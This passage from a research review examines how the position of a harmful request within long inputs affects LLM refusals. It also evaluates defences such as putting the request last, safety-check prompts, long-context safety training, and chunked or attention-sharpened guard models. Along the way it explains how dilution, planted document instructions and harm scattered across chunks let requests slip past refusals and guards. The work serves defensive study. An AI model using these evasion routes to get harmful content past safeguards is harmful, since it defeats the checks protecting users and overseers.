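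With 100 pairs of requests and five runs of each prompt, the main experiment would need 16,000 prompts per model, containing about 880 million tokens of filler. To check whether the automatic judge's errors varied across combinations, people who did not know the request's position would label a sample of answers from each one. They would label immediate refusals, delayed refusals, confused replies and harmful answers separately.

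The analysis would treat the 100 pairs, not the 16,000 answers, as the independent units. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* took a similar approach with 60 requests and ten runs per condition. It estimated error by repeatedly resampling whole requests with all their runs, so repeated answers to one request did not count as independent evidence.

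## Which changes to prompts, training and screening reduce the effect of position?

The simplest change is to put the user's request after any long text, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused harmful requests most often in that position. This takes almost no effort, but an application can do it only when it assembles the prompt itself. Adding safety instructions to the prompt has produced larger measured gains, and splitting long inputs into short pieces helps guard models catch much of the harmful content they would otherwise miss. Most of the evidence concerns long inputs in general, because researchers have rarely compared positions before and after a change.

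### Putting the request last

Shah and colleagues suggest that applications that handle long documents should automatically place the user's request at the end. For example, an application with one box for a question and another for uploaded files could put the files before the question.

AI companies already give developers similar advice, but to improve answers rather than refusal. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question and instructions, when the input exceeds 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's earlier *long context tips* page reports that putting the question at the end improved answers by up to 30% in tests. According to Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a third-party prompt guide, Google also recommends asking the question after the long text.

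A model that follows late requests more accurately may also give more useful help with harmful ones when it fails to refuse. In Llama and Qwen, attacks succeeded less often with the request at the end than at the start, so more frequent refusals outweighed any such effect. But moving a request from the middle to the end would have produced more harmful answers from Qwen, which seems to have missed many requests in the middle.

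Applications also can't control the order of text within a user's message. In the HarmBench test, the request and the filler were in the same message, and any user can type a request and paste 30 pages after it. The application would have to find the request and repeat it at the end. This would probably require another model, which could also miss the request.

The browser agent's software rebuilds the prompt before every action, so it can put the goal last each time. Other agents keep a running conversation in which the user's request comes first and web pages, files and tool results accumulate after it. To keep the goal last, their software would have to repeat it after each new result.

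### Planted instructions above the request

Putting the request last also places it after any instruction planted in a document. This should make planted instructions less effective, because they tend to work better near the end of a text, and most of the models Li and colleagues tested resisted them better in this order. Anthropic also advises developers to wrap each document in tags, which show the model where the document ends and the request begins. The company presents the tags as a way to organise the prompt, not as a defence.

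Neither Shah and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured both risks, and the two groups used different models. A joint test would compare placing the request before the documents with placing it after the same documents. It would use three kinds of prompt: a harmful request, an ordinary request with an instruction planted in the document, and an ordinary request with a clean document. The prompts with clean documents would show whether the order also affects how well the model does its task.

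### Telling the model to check for harm

A prompt can also tell the model to look for harm before it starts the task. Chu and colleagues tested this by asking models to translate 94 hateful passages, each without any harmless text around it. With the check, the rate of harmful translations fell below 5% for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%.

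For every model, the decision to translate or refuse matched its safety judgement in more than 93.5% of cases. Writing out the judgement puts a statement about the harm just before the answer, which might help when the harmful text is thousands of tokens away.

However, Chu and colleagues did not try the safety check in their position test. A model that skips a passage in the middle of an input when translating might also skip it when checking. The models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested became worse at finding harmful sentences as inputs grew longer. Every passage used to test the safety check was harmful, so the results don't show how often the check would make models refuse harmless documents.

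Lu and colleagues tested safety instructions on much longer inputs. One instruction reminded the model to behave responsibly, and a stronger one told it to put safety ahead of helpfulness. These are the shares of cases in which the model responded safely both with the request before the document and with it after:

| Model | No safety instruction | Reminder | Safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% |
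| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% |

These scores also limit how much the order can matter. The safe rate for each order must be at least as high as the combined score, and it can't exceed 100%, so:

gap between the two orders ≤ 100% − share of cases safe in both orders

With the stronger instruction, the gap between requests at the start and at the end is at most 4.8 points for GPT-4o and 15.6 for Llama. Without any safety instruction, the gap could have been as large as 59.6 points for GPT-4o and 86.6 for Llama, but it may have been much smaller, so the scores don't prove that the effect of position shrank. They do show that little of this gap can remain in GPT-4o with the stronger instruction. Lu and colleagues did not test requests in the middle.

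The stronger instruction did not fully remove the effect of adding a document. With that instruction, Llama's safe rate was 96.2% without a document and at most 92.2% with one, averaged across the two orders. The benchmark contains only risky requests, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary requests the stronger instruction would block.

### Training on long inputs

Training might make a model refuse harmful requests reliably at every depth without extra instructions. Huang and colleagues built a training set of 17,000 long examples covering eight tasks. Only the question is harmful in five tasks, part of the surrounding text is harmful in two, and all of the surrounding text is harmful in one. They fine-tuned six models with up to 8 billion parameters, using inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

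On their multiple-choice test, the share of safe answers rose by 3.4 to 15.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, going from 51.4% to 66.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 43.2% to 50.6%. Average scores on general ability tests did not fall. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 examples.

Much of the gain did not depend on long text. In a separate comparison that mixed in general training data for long inputs, Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.5% with the full safety examples and 50.4% with only their questions and answers. The short versions delivered nearly two thirds of the gain. On a task where only part of the text was harmful, so position could matter, Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe answers fell from 52.5% to 43.5%.

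Huang and colleagues inserted harmful statements at depths 5% apart in some tasks, but did not report varying the position of the user's request. In one task, 10 to 30 harmless conversations came before the harmful one. This put the harmful request near the end, where Llama and Qwen already refused most often. The published scores combine all depths, so they can't show whether training reduced the effect of position.

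The main test also covers the middle of long inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues ran it at 32,000 tokens and shortened longer inputs by cutting text from the middle. If they centred the cut, a 100,000-token input lost everything between depths of 16% and 84%, including any harmful statement there. They also tested at 128,000 tokens, which is enough to fit that input whole. Qwen2.5-7B still gained 15 points, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 1.4.

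Detectors of planted instructions provide better evidence that training can remove a position effect. The DeBERTa detector was trained on examples with instructions at the start, middle and end, and it worked almost equally well at all three positions. Developers could vary the position of harmful requests in the same way when training chat models to refuse.

### Splitting the input for a guard model

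Chen, Wu and Hu tested two remedies that require no further training of the guard model. In one, chunked detection, the software splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, and the guard classifies each piece separately. If it labels any piece unsafe, the whole input counts as unsafe.

Screening the input in separate chunks reverses most of the dilution. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but as much as 78% of a 128-word chunk. The passage's depth in the full input should also stop mattering, because the guard classifies each chunk without seeing the others. This is a prediction, since Chen, Wu and Hu did not publish results by depth for either remedy.

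The chunks do not overlap, so a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. With 128-word chunks, a randomly placed 100-word passage would be cut 77% of the time. Even so, 128 words was the best of the four chunk sizes for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, so guards can evidently detect many harmful passages when they see only part of the passage.

### Sharpening attention

The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, changes how the guard processes the input. It applies only to the small share of attention heads that focus most consistently on unsafe passages. Lowering the temperature τ of the softmax in those heads exaggerates the differences between tokens:

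new weight = old weight^(1/τ)

A temperature of 0.5 squares every weight. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage among 20,000 filler tokens, this raises the weight of each passage token from 20 to 400 and leaves each filler token's weight at 1. The passage's share of attention rises from 4.8% to 50%.

In a weaker position, with a weight of 10, the passage's share would rise from 2.4% to 20%. Sharpening could therefore make the passage detectable at both positions without removing the difference between them.

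### How much the remedies help guards

Chen, Wu and Hu chose the settings for each guard according to the length of the input and whether it was a prompt or a response. The guard first read the whole input, and the remedy applied only if the guard found nothing unsafe. These are the averages for six guards:

| Test set | Measure | Guard alone | With chunks | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
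| Passages in Wikipedia text | F1 score | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Requests after many harmful dialogues | Unsafe recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Requests in harmless filler, using Shah and colleagues' method | Unsafe recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long responses, first set | F1 score | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long responses, second set | F1 score | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe items that a guard flags with the share of flagged items that are unsafe. Across the five test sets, chunking raised the score by about 22 points on average, and sharpening raised it by about 13. In Wikipedia inputs of 32,768 words, chunking raised the average score from 40.2 to 79.4. The benefit depended heavily on the guard. Two Nemotron guards gained about 40 points on average from chunking, while PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs well, gained nothing.

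Splitting the document into chunks also helped when Chu and colleagues placed a guard model in front of a translating model. Chunks of up to 300 words cut GPT-5.2's rate of harmful translations from 95.7% to 17.0% with Llama Guard 2, and from 75.5% to 3.2% with Llama Guard 3.

### False alarms and computing costs

Each extra chunk gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent:

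false alarm rate for the whole input = 1 − 0.99^(number of chunks)

The rate would be 47% with 64 chunks and over 99% with 512. The measured rates at 32,768 words were lower, at 34.9% with 64 chunks and 75.5% with 512.

Choosing the chunk size according to input length avoids the highest false alarm rates. Across all input lengths in the Wikipedia test, the false alarm rate was 16.9% for the guards alone, 29.4% with chunks and 21.9% with sharpening. Real documents could produce more false alarms than the pre-filtered Wikipedia text that Chen, Wu and Hu used.

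Chunked detection also requires more computing. The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as usual for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many for the longest, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 times for sharpening. But chunked detection works with almost any guard, while sharpening works only with open-weight models because it requires access to the guard's internal attention.

### Harm spread across chunks

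Chunked detection is likely to fail when no single chunk reveals the harm. For the scattered requests in Fu and colleagues' book experiment, a guard reading 128 words at a time would usually see each piece alone, and many pieces gave no hint of harm. Overlapping chunks would help when a passage crosses a chunk boundary, but not when the pieces are thousands of words apart.

The guard's first reading of the whole input could still catch such a request, but dilution makes that reading unreliable. Chen, Wu and Hu did not test harm scattered in this way. Screening the model's answer as well as the input might help, because a harmful answer would bring the scattered pieces together.
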